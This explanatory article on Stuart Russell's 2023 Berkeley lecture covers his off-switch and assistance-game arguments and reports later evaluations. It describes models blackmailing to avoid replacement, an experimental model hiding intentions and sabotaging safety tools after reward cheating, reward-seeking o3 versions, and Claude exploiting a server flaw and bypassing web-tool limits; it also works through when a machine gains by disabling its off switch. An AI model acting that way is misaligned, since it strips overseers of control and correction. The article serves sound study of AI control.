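# Stuart Russell's 2023 lecture "How Not to Destroy the World with AI"

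## The lecture of 5 April 2023 and the book behind it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave "How Not to Destroy the World with AI", a public lecture about the control of artificial intelligence, at the University of California, Berkeley, on 5 April 2023. Russell is a professor at Berkeley and co-author with Peter Norvig of the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He also founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that works on technical AI safety. CITRIS, a technology research institute of the University of California, hosted the lecture with the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab.

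The lecture opened a CITRIS series called "Four Distinguished Lectures on the Status and Future of AI". The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan and the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson spoke on the next three Wednesdays. Admission was free, and CITRIS (2023) also announced a livestream from the Banatao Auditorium on the Berkeley campus. In his abstract, Russell wrote that it is reasonable to expect AI will eventually make many kinds of real-world decisions better than people do. He asked whether people would then lose control over their future, as Alan Turing had suggested, or whether AI would complement human intelligence. He answered that both views are correct but concern "completely different forms of AI", and that the field would have to change direction to reach the better one. He said he would argue that this change is both possible and necessary,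 and that it raises questions at the foundations of moral philosophy.

Russell argues that AI researchers build machines to pursue objectives that people fix in advance. Such a machine pursues its objective whether or not the result is good for anyone, and as machines become better than people at making decisions, people risk losing control. He proposes building machines that serve people's preferences without knowing at the start what those preferences are, so that they have to learn them from what people do. Such a machine has reason to follow requests, to act cautiously when it cannot tell what people want, and to let people switch it off. Russell argues that language models such as ChatGPT, which learn to imitate human writing, do not solve the problem, because they may pick up goals that are harmless in a person but dangerous in a machine.

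The fullest record of the lecture is a 58-minute video, *How Not To Destroy The World With AI* (UCTV, 2023), which the University of California's television channel dated 16 June. A blog post of 24 April, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (New Savanna, 2023), has transcripts of two stretches. The first starts about 36 minutes in, where Russell sets out his remedy and skips a proof for lack of time, and the second about 51 minutes in, where he turns to language models. The transcripts are rough, with errors such as "painting the wool" for "painting the wall". *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), CHAI's account of its year, lists a news report by Rachel Leven, published in Berkeley News on 7 April with a headline that calls AI a "civilization-ending" technology. Russell states many of the same ideas more fully in two documents from the same months, a set of slides from about May, *Safe AI*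 (Russell, 2023), and his written testimony of 25 July, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023).

### The terms of the argument

AI researchers use the word *agent* for anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The *Safe AI* slides show an agent as sensory input, then a question mark, then behaviour. A chess program and a person are both agents in this sense.

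An *objective* is the goal or score that an agent's actions are meant to achieve. People supply the objectives of machines. Russell gave the senators two everyday examples. Programmers define checkmate and design algorithms that pursue it, and a driver enters a destination in a navigation app, which finds a route. *Preferences* belong to people and are much broader. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell uses the word for everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. The driver also prefers to arrive alive and not to run over a dog on the way, but doesn't enter those preferences in the app.

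Russell takes the field to be aiming at *general-purpose AI*, also known as artificial general intelligence or AGI. In the slides he described it as AI that can quickly learn high-quality behaviour in "any" task environment (his quotation marks). To the Senate he spoke of machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension. The first definition stresses learning across tasks, while the second sets human performance as the standard. The definition he gave at Oxford in February 2025, as reported in Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, combined the two by describing AGI as AI that quickly learns to do any task in any environment as well as a human being or better. Russell told the senators that AI researchers have little to say about sentience and that the concern is competence, as it is for a person losing at chess to a better program.

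Russell calls the usual way of building AI the *standard model*. People make a machine that is good at achieving objectives, give it an objective, and leave it to achieve that objective. He borrowed the phrase from physics because the approach is so widespread. Control theory, statistics, operations research and economics all use this approach.

The standard model is based on a definition of intelligence that early AI researchers took from the idea of rationality in philosophy and economics. In the lecture, Russell defined a machine as *intelligent* insofar as one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. He then replaced "its objectives" with "our objectives" to define a *beneficial* machine. "Expect" has its statistical sense here, so a machine that chooses well but has bad luck still counts as intelligent.

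Let M be the score over outcomes that someone has built into the machine, and H the score that expresses what people actually prefer. The old definition rates a machine by the expected value of M, and Russell's rates it by the expected value of H. If M and H give the same score to every possible outcome, a machine that maximizes the expected value of one also maximizes that of the other. If they differ, a machine can maximize the expected value of M and still do badly on H.

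Russell gave a real example of such a gap in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020). Engineers usually train an image classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Google learned that some are much worse than others when its software labelled a human being as a gorilla, whereas hardly anyone minds if it confuses two breeds of terrier. With about 20,000 visual categories, there are some 400 million ways to mistake one thing for another, and nobody has ever written down how bad each one is.

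The slides for Russell's 2020 talk at TU Wien in Vienna, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, suggest how the field came to adopt the wrong definition. They place a third line above the other two, a definition of human intelligence: a person is intelligent insofar as one can expect what they do to further their own goals. This definition does little damage when applied to people, because their objectives are already their own. A machine has no objectives until somebody supplies them, and the definition doesn't address whether they are the right ones.

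### *Human Compatible* and its three principles

Russell is criticising a tradition he helped to teach. According to SCAI's short biography, *Stuart RUSSELL*, he took a degree in physics at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, then joined the Berkeley faculty. His textbook with Norvig first appeared in 1995. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to UC Irvine's *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*. In January 2026 he told an audience that the first edition had missed what he calls the King Midas problem, the harm that follows when a machine delivers exactly what someone asked for. Koch, who was in the audience, writes in *Germansplaining* that this was the most poignant moment of the session.

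Russell's research turned to the problem of control in the decade before 2023. He later recalled, in *AI and Uncertainty*, that it "just sprang into my mind" that the purpose of AI was in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience. Nobody can write that down as a formula, so a machine that serves it has to be uncertain about its goal.

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* came out in October 2019 and is the source of most of what Russell said at Berkeley. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the book's three principles word for word. He means them as guidance for the people who design machines, not as rules to be coded in.

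The first reads: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Because this is its only objective, a machine built this way does not pursue its own survival or any task for its own sake.

Russell then breaks with the standard model by saying that the machine is "initially uncertain about what those preferences are." He wants it to give some probability, however small, to every preference a person could logically have, because a machine cannot learn that something is true if it ruled it out from the start.

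The last principle is that the "ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Behaviour here includes any choice between options. In the lecture, Russell extended it to the whole written record of humanity, which he described as a record of people doing things and other people being upset about it. One technique for learning from behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what someone wants from what they do.

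In the published version of the same text, Russell adds that the new model includes the standard model as a special case, in which people specify their objectives completely and correctly and the machine has nothing left to be uncertain about. He thinks this case is unlikely, so he objects less to optimisation itself than to the assumption that people can get the objective right beforehand. In *If We Succeed*, an essay from spring 2022, Russell (2022) writes that the standard model has been increasingly successful but will become progressively untenable as AI moves into real-world applications, where objectives are hard to specify.

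### One title, several talks

Russell had been giving talks under this title for three years before the Berkeley lecture. He used it in New York in February 2020 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main scientific meetings in the field. In an interview with the Carnegie Council the same day, he said that he had not heard any pushback "that holds together", but that he did not know whether his approach was the final solution or only a step in the right direction.

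An online version followed on 8 September 2020, and TU Wien's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives its abstract. Another followed on 3 December, which UC San Diego's *How Not to Destroy the World with AI* (2020) announced as the annual lecture of its Institute for Practical Ethics. King's *A Human-Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes Russell at San Diego on the puzzle that the second principle creates: how can a machine act in the service of our objectives "when it doesn't even know what they are?" He called the puzzle solvable.

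Russell's framing of the talk changed over time. In the two abstracts from 2020 he cited Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as having raised the alarm. For Berkeley he cited Turing. Turing's prediction that machines would at some stage take control had already appeared on the opening slide in Vienna. Russell gave another version, undated, at UC Irvine with the subtitle "On Second Thoughts". By then the news media were full of claims that AGI was within reach, and according to UC Irvine, he argued that Turing was right to be concerned but wrong to think doom inevitable. The title reappeared at the DLD conference in Munich in January 2026, for a conversation with Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, which DLD has on video.

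Much of the Berkeley lecture had already appeared in the book and the earlier talks. The Vienna slides include the criticism of the standard model, uncertainty about preferences, behaviour as evidence of those preferences, and the machine that accepts being switched off. They also include the *assistance game*, the mathematical model in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it has to discover.

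At Berkeley, though, Russell said that machines would never in practice finish learning what people want, because in whole areas of life there is no human behaviour to learn from and people do not know their own preferences either. This goes further than the wording of the second principle, where "initially uncertain" might suggest that the machine studies people for a while and then knows what they want. He complained that the word "alignment" encourages the same idea, as if one could line up the machine with the human "and then off they go".

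The new element in 2023 was the language models. In the Carnegie Council interview three years earlier, Russell had said that one could not really have a conversation with a digital assistant, and had guessed that the field would work out language in the 2020s. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three weeks before the lecture. CHAI's progress report for that year calls the release of ChatGPT a turning point. The Vienna slides deal with machines whose objective somebody has written down, and do not mention language models. A model that learns by imitating people may instead acquire goals that nobody chose.

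Russell therefore distinguished between two kinds of human goals. Some are *common goals*, such as mitigating climate change, where everyone is content no matter who does the work. Others are *indexical goals*, which are tied to whoever holds them. A person who wants coffee gains nothing if the robot drinks it, and if the goal is to become ruler of the universe, it matters a great deal who has it. In the lecture he presented only indexical goals as a danger in a machine that imitates us. In the *Safe AI* slides, about a month later, he warned that a machine's pursuit of common goals is "also potentially very bad".

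## Why Russell thinks fixed objectives lead to loss of control

Russell's argument against the standard model has five premises:

1. Machines will come to make better real-world decisions than people do.
2. Intelligence is power to shape the world.
3. People build machines to optimise fixed objectives.
4. People cannot state their own objectives completely and correctly.
5. A capable machine with a wrong objective has reason to prevent people from correcting it.

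If all five are true, people will share the world with machines that are better than humans at getting results, pursue the wrong results, and prevent anyone from fixing the mistake. Russell wrote in 2022 that people would then have to keep power forever over machines much more powerful than they are. In May 2023 he told CNN that he had been thinking for about a decade about how to do this.

Russell's argument does not depend on when AI overtakes people. He expects no single moment when that happens, because a machine can be far ahead of people in one ability and very poor in another. In 2022 he thought that general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he called existing systems' understanding of language brittle. He was more confident that people would keep trying to build it. He estimated that using it to give everyone on Earth a respectable developed-country standard of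 living would raise world output almost tenfold, and that the extra income would have a present value of about $13.5 quadrillion.

Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other people want or do. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had objected that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, based on *Human Compatible*, Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but still survive only because people allow it.

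### Midas, the coffee robot and social media

The King Midas problem is named after the legendary king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and forgot that this included his food and his daughter. Russell also points out that when a genie grants people three wishes, they always use the third to undo the first two.

Engineers face the same difficulty in ordinary work. The Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that most people would say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But a very cautious car drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. She had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

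Midas's mistake would matter less if people could always take the wish back. Russell uses the example of a coffee robot to show why they might not be able to. A robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so a robot whose only goal is fetching coffee has a reason to stay on. Russell described a small mathematical version of this example in a public Facebook discussion in 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In that version, the robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee, a person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

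Suppose the reward for getting the coffee is 1. Let q be the robot's chance of success if nobody interferes, and p the chance that the person switches it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is (1 − p)q. If it presses the button, its expected reward is q. Pressing the button therefore raises its expected reward by pq, which is more than zero however small p is. The robot has this incentive even if it doesn't fear death or want power, because its reward depends only on the coffee.

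"Just switch it off" is probably the most common reply Russell hears from AI researchers. He answers that a superintelligent machine will have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it. He says people can no more count on switching such a machine off than on beating the Go program AlphaGo by "putting stones on the right squares".

Russell's main real-world example is social media. A company builds a system that chooses what people see, and sets it to maximize clicks or viewing time. The system can raise its score by showing people what they already like or by changing what they like. *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast with Russell, explains that people with strong political opinions are easier to predict, and that a system that can predict its users can offer them more things they will click on.

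There is little doubt that the companies in this example chose poor objectives. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said in the 2019 discussion that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier. The evidence that these systems push people towards extreme material is weaker. Quanta Magazine reported that YouTube did this, citing research and users' experiences. One of those users, a researcher, was offered white supremacist videos after watching Trump rallies.

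Russell goes further and says that the algorithms have turned people into "more predictable versions of themselves". Establishing this would require evidence that users' tastes changed, that the recommendations changed them, and that the users became easier to predict as a result. One viewer's YouTube recommendations can't establish that. Russell stated the claim flatly in 2019 but prefaced it with "I think" in 2023, and 80,000 Hours said "we can't be sure" about the damage. The claim is a plausible account of what a click-maximizing system would learn to do, but his argument depends only on the better-supported point that a large company gave a powerful system the wrong objective.

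### The exchange with LeCun

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. Russell replied with his example of the coffee robot, which disables the person even though it has no instincts.

LeCun said he understood the point but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" in choosing the machines' objectives. He expected engineers to add safeguards, as they put brakes in cars. He also said that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of tasks that end, but a machine told to maximize clicks or profit would keep its reason to survive because its task is never finished.

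Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If r is the chance that retaliation stops the robot, pressing the button gives it an expected reward of (1 − r)q, so pressing it is worthwhile only if r is smaller than p. This is a fair correction to the coffee example, though the threat of retaliation protects people less as machines become better at avoiding it. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch, and Russell replied that this is one of the things he is trying to prevent. The force field also shows the problem with adding safeguards one at a time, since a large penalty for harming people would keep the robot from pressing the button but not from building a force field, which would harm nobody and prevent the robot from being switched off just as well.

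Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered, and gave Facebook's objective of maximizing clicks as an example. LeCun thought this unremarkable, since the company had seen bad side effects and corrected them. But Russell thought it showed that engineers could get the objective wrong even for a platform that was not especially intelligent.

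LeCun also said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell's counterexample was the fossil fuel industry. People created corporations to maximize profit and did not intend to endanger humanity, but according to Russell, the oil companies foresaw global warming fifty years ago and outmanoeuvred everyone else.

By the end, LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objective. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a dangerous machine whose objective they could not change. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

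LeCun's case depends on engineers being able to correct machines. He pointed out that they can change a machine's software directly, whereas lawmakers can only influence people from outside. This is an advantage when the machine cannot foresee or block the change. But the coffee robot has a reason to block it, and LeCun's answer was to design other machines to police the dangerous ones. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that those machines could also have the wrong objectives.

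### Would an intelligent machine know better?

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the idea of intelligence behind Russell's argument. She criticized his example of a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. She thought a machine with general intelligence would have too much common sense and social judgment to do this. She also thought its objectives would develop together with its intelligence as it became part of human society, rather than being "inserted" by people. Mitchell admitted that she could not prove that general intelligence needs these human qualities.

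David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, made a similar complaint in his review of *Human Compatible* for *Nature*. Russell had imagined a machine that suffocates humanity while making the oceans less acidic, and Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in it. He was also unconvinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive.

Russell had already answered the same argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the machine may understand the problems perfectly well, but its objective doesn't include avoiding them. He relied on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a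 better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. He asked people who doubted that superhuman AI was possible what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

The reply refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it doesn't settle which goals a machine will have in practice. Mitchell saw something here that Russell's argument left out. Her timetable of "many decades, if not centuries" now looks far too slow, but the developers of today's most capable systems don't write in the goals by hand. The systems acquire whatever goals they have in training, much of it on human writing. Mitchell expected machines to acquire human values as well, while Russell came to fear that they would also acquire some human goals.

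### Language models and borrowed goals

In 2022 Russell wrote that the dangerous objectives would be ones "that we ourselves have inserted". Language models do not fit this description well. Developers do give them a fixed objective in training, to predict the next word of a text. In a second stage, people rate the model's answers, which Russell compares to telling a dog that it has been good or bad. But nobody can tell from either step what the finished model is trying to do, if anything. "We don't know if they have their own internal goals," he told CNN. He thought it natural that they would, because the people who wrote the training text had purposes, and a system trained to imitate them could end up with similar ones.

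Whether it is dangerous for a machine to copy a person's goal depends partly on whether the goal is common or indexical. A common goal, such as mitigating climate change, stays the same when copied, but an indexical goal changes because "I" now refers to the machine. A machine could still pursue a common goal by terrible means, as Mitchell's example from Russell shows.

A machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning avoids this mistake. It watches Russell drink coffee every morning, concludes that he likes coffee, and makes him a cup. The Future of Life Institute reported an earlier version of the example, in which the robot should learn how important coffee is to the person, not to itself. An imitator watches the same mornings and learns to act like a coffee drinker. This is why Russell said in the lecture that "Imitation learning is not alignment," which is the last line of New Savanna's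 transcript.

Russell illustrated this with the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine. In February 2023 it told Kevin Roose, a reporter at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Wanting a partner is an indexical goal that is harmless in most people, but nobody at Microsoft had asked for the chatbot to have it.

However, the episode is weak evidence that the chatbot had such a goal. Human writing contains many declarations of love, and a model that predicts text can produce one without pursuing anything, just as a novelist can write a jealous husband's lines. Roose had also invited the chatbot to talk about its hidden, darker side. There would be better evidence of a goal if, for example, the model kept working towards the same end in different situations and changed its methods when something got in the way. Researchers have since looked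 for this kind of behaviour.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The nearest thing to Russell's coffee robot appeared in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company and let it discover that it might be replaced. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. In one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

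Nobody had given these models the goal of surviving, and Anthropic's explanation is close to Russell's worry about imitation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company tracing the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If this is right, the model copied a machine character from such text rather than reasoning, as the coffee robot does, that it had to survive to finish a task. Russell had expected models to copy the goals of human beings. Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way. The scenarios were artificial, and one trigger was conflict between the model's assigned goals.

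Anthropic has since described cases in which a model acts against a user's instructions to pursue a goal of its own that nobody specified, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation.

Other studies concern what models learn from the scores they receive in training. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader's score is a fixed objective in Russell's sense. LeCun said in 2019 that AI systems optimise an objective during training and then carry out their tasks "with no regards to the objective". However, a model might learn to infer what the grader rewards and do that, even if its developers intended something else.

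Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. A model that follows its developers should therefore change in the opposite direction from one that follows its grader.

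The researchers next gave both copies a coding task that neither could complete without breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at nearly the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers now supposedly preferred a finished task. The team found the same upward trend, on average over 14 coding tests, for trivial style choices such as single or double quotation marks. These results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show how the released model behaves.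 But they count against LeCun's view that the objective no longer matters after training.

This finding is partly an example of each kind of problem. If the grader rewards something its developers did not intend, they have set the wrong objective, as Midas did. But they never asked the model to care about the grader, and a model that does may behave well only while it believes it is being scored. A November 2025 Anthropic study of cheating for reward on coding tasks suggests that the first problem can lead to the second. International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that an experimental model in the study began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

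The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 look more like plain cases of incomplete objectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

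Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal impact. Most of them make sense as ways of finishing a task when the instructions or restrictions failed to rule them out. Russell expects a machine with an incomplete objective to behave this way. The actions are not evidence that Claude wanted anything beyond the task or tried to stop people from correcting it.

Anthropic considered its earlier cybersecurity incidents, in which models working on hacking exercises took offensive actions that could do real harm, much more serious. When researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead. But Anthropic found that the models never departed from their assigned exercises or tried to hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task, which a machine built like the coffee robot would have no reason to do.

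## Machines that are uncertain about what people want

Russell's remedy for the coffee robot is a machine that serves the person's preferences but starts out uncertain about them.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical game. Russell was one of the four authors. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and the following parts:

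- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a parameter θ (theta), which stands for the person's preferences;
- a reward r(s, a, b; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a, the machine's action b and the preferences θ;
- starting probabilities for the state and for θ, which both players know;
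- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The person sees θ at the start and the machine does not. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

Because the person and the machine share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the machine what they value. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two office supplies, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. But a machine that saw this, and had started by treating every paperclip value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would estimate the value at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each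 instead, those two items are worth 0.04 less, but a machine that interprets the choice as a sign that the person values both about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this kind of teaching because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching.

In the lecture, Russell said that the game with one person and one machine reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state and so assigns probabilities to what is hidden. The proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who gives the machine an action and the person a rule for what to do under each possible θ. Only θ is hidden from the coordinator, so the machine can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ. The reduction makes the game much easier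 to solve than cooperative games in general, though still hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later reduced the computation needed by another exponential factor.

The behaviour Russell described in the lecture follows from these probabilities. If the person says "stop", the machine lowers its estimate of the value of continuing, so obeying is usually its best choice. If an action would be very good under some values of θ, very bad under others and impossible to undo, the machine gains by finding out more before it acts. Asking permission is often the easiest way to do so. Nobody has to program obedience or caution as separate rules, but the machine stays obedient and cautious only while the person's answer could still improve its choice.

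### The off-switch proof

The proof that Russell skipped in the lecture comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), and takes only a few lines.

A machine is considering an action but is uncertain about U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, which has an expected value of E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person decide. A person who judges correctly allows the action if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative, so deferring has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)].

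Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring is never worse than the best alternative, and it is better if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to the person yields 7 on average, because the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

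Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields 7(1 − e) − 3e = 7 − 10e. The machine stops deferring once e exceeds 0.3, which is its own chance of being wrong about the action. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
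|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain about what people want gains nothing by deferring to someone, even someone who never makes mistakes, and does worse by deferring to anyone who sometimes does. People would sometimes want a machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

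Russell's summary in the lecture slightly overstated the result. According to New Savanna's transcript, he said that the machine has a positive incentive to allow shutdown as long as it "is uncertain about how the human is going to choose". But a machine can't predict the choice of a person who decides by tossing a coin, and in the example deferring to that person is worth only 2, while acting is worth 4. The incentive requires that the machine be unsure whether the action is good and that the person's choice depend on whether it is.

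A fixed error rate is also a crude model of human mistakes. In the paper, the person errs less often when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C). Here π′ measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive, but a machine that is less confident than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it.

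### Wrong assumptions and finished learning

The proof gives no protection if the machine has a *misspecified model*, a set of assumptions about people that leaves out the truth. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed how a single programming error can produce such a model. In the example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error by the programmers makes the machine calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

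The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky action higher whichever value θ has, so nothing the person says can change its choice. The person loses 50 in the 5% of cases where θ is 1, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. The most the person can gain in any other case is 2. A shutdown command does not help, because the machine has no reason to obey it. When Carey hard-coded obedience to the command, the expected result rose to 0.9, but a machine that could avoid situations where the command worked would do so.

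Russell's defence is his rule that a machine should start without ruling out any possible preference. He relied on it in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recorded in the blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He added that if the machine settled on preferences only 0.1% different from the real ones, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. However, a sign error is not a small difference. Carey also points out that no computer can reason over every possible set of values, so designers will have to take shortcuts, any of which could leave out people's real values.

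Yudkowsky's own objection was that a machine defers to people only while it has something to learn from them. It could resist them even before it has finished learning. If it can foresee that it will one day have all the useful evidence, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, keep learning, and act on its conclusions later.

In the worked example, suppose the machine could disable its off switch, discover the value of U on its own without losing any utility, and then act only if U is positive. Its expected utility would be 7, which is as good as deferring to a perfect judge and better than deferring to an imperfect one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap in their model, where the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision.

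Russell replied that "do nothing, keep observing" is also an action, so the machine should propose it and let the person decide. Nobody has a reason to object if observing is certain to be harmless. But if the machine is blocking the train tracks while it observes, the person may well object, and the theorem applies again. This is a good answer when the person judges well, but a machine that expects the person to make mistakes can still gain by not asking.

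Russell and Yudkowsky disagree most about what the machine would end up learning. A machine that stops deferring to people does no harm by their standards if it has correctly learned what they want, but one that has learned something else is the kind they most need to switch off. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people now know how to write down would leave the machine with values far from human ones. Russell thinks this could happen only if the designers had ruled out what people actually want at the start. Carey's example suggests that designers could do so by accident, which makes Yudkowsky's objection hard to dismiss for a first attempt at such a machine.

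### Machines with private information

Russell is also a co-author of a paper that limits the off-switch result. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

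| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code on that version is worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because running it is worth +2 on average. The expected value is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. In this case, the machine bypasses a perfectly rational person for that person's benefit.

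The machine can always defer if the person knows everything it knows. But Garber and colleagues found games in which telling the person more, or the machine less, makes the machine defer less. Giving the two a limited way to communicate can also make it defer less. The original theorem also assumes that asking the person does not itself lower the payoff. In the earlier example, with a perfect judge, the machine would stop deferring if asking lowered the payoff by more than 3.

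### Irrational people, conflicting people and other targets

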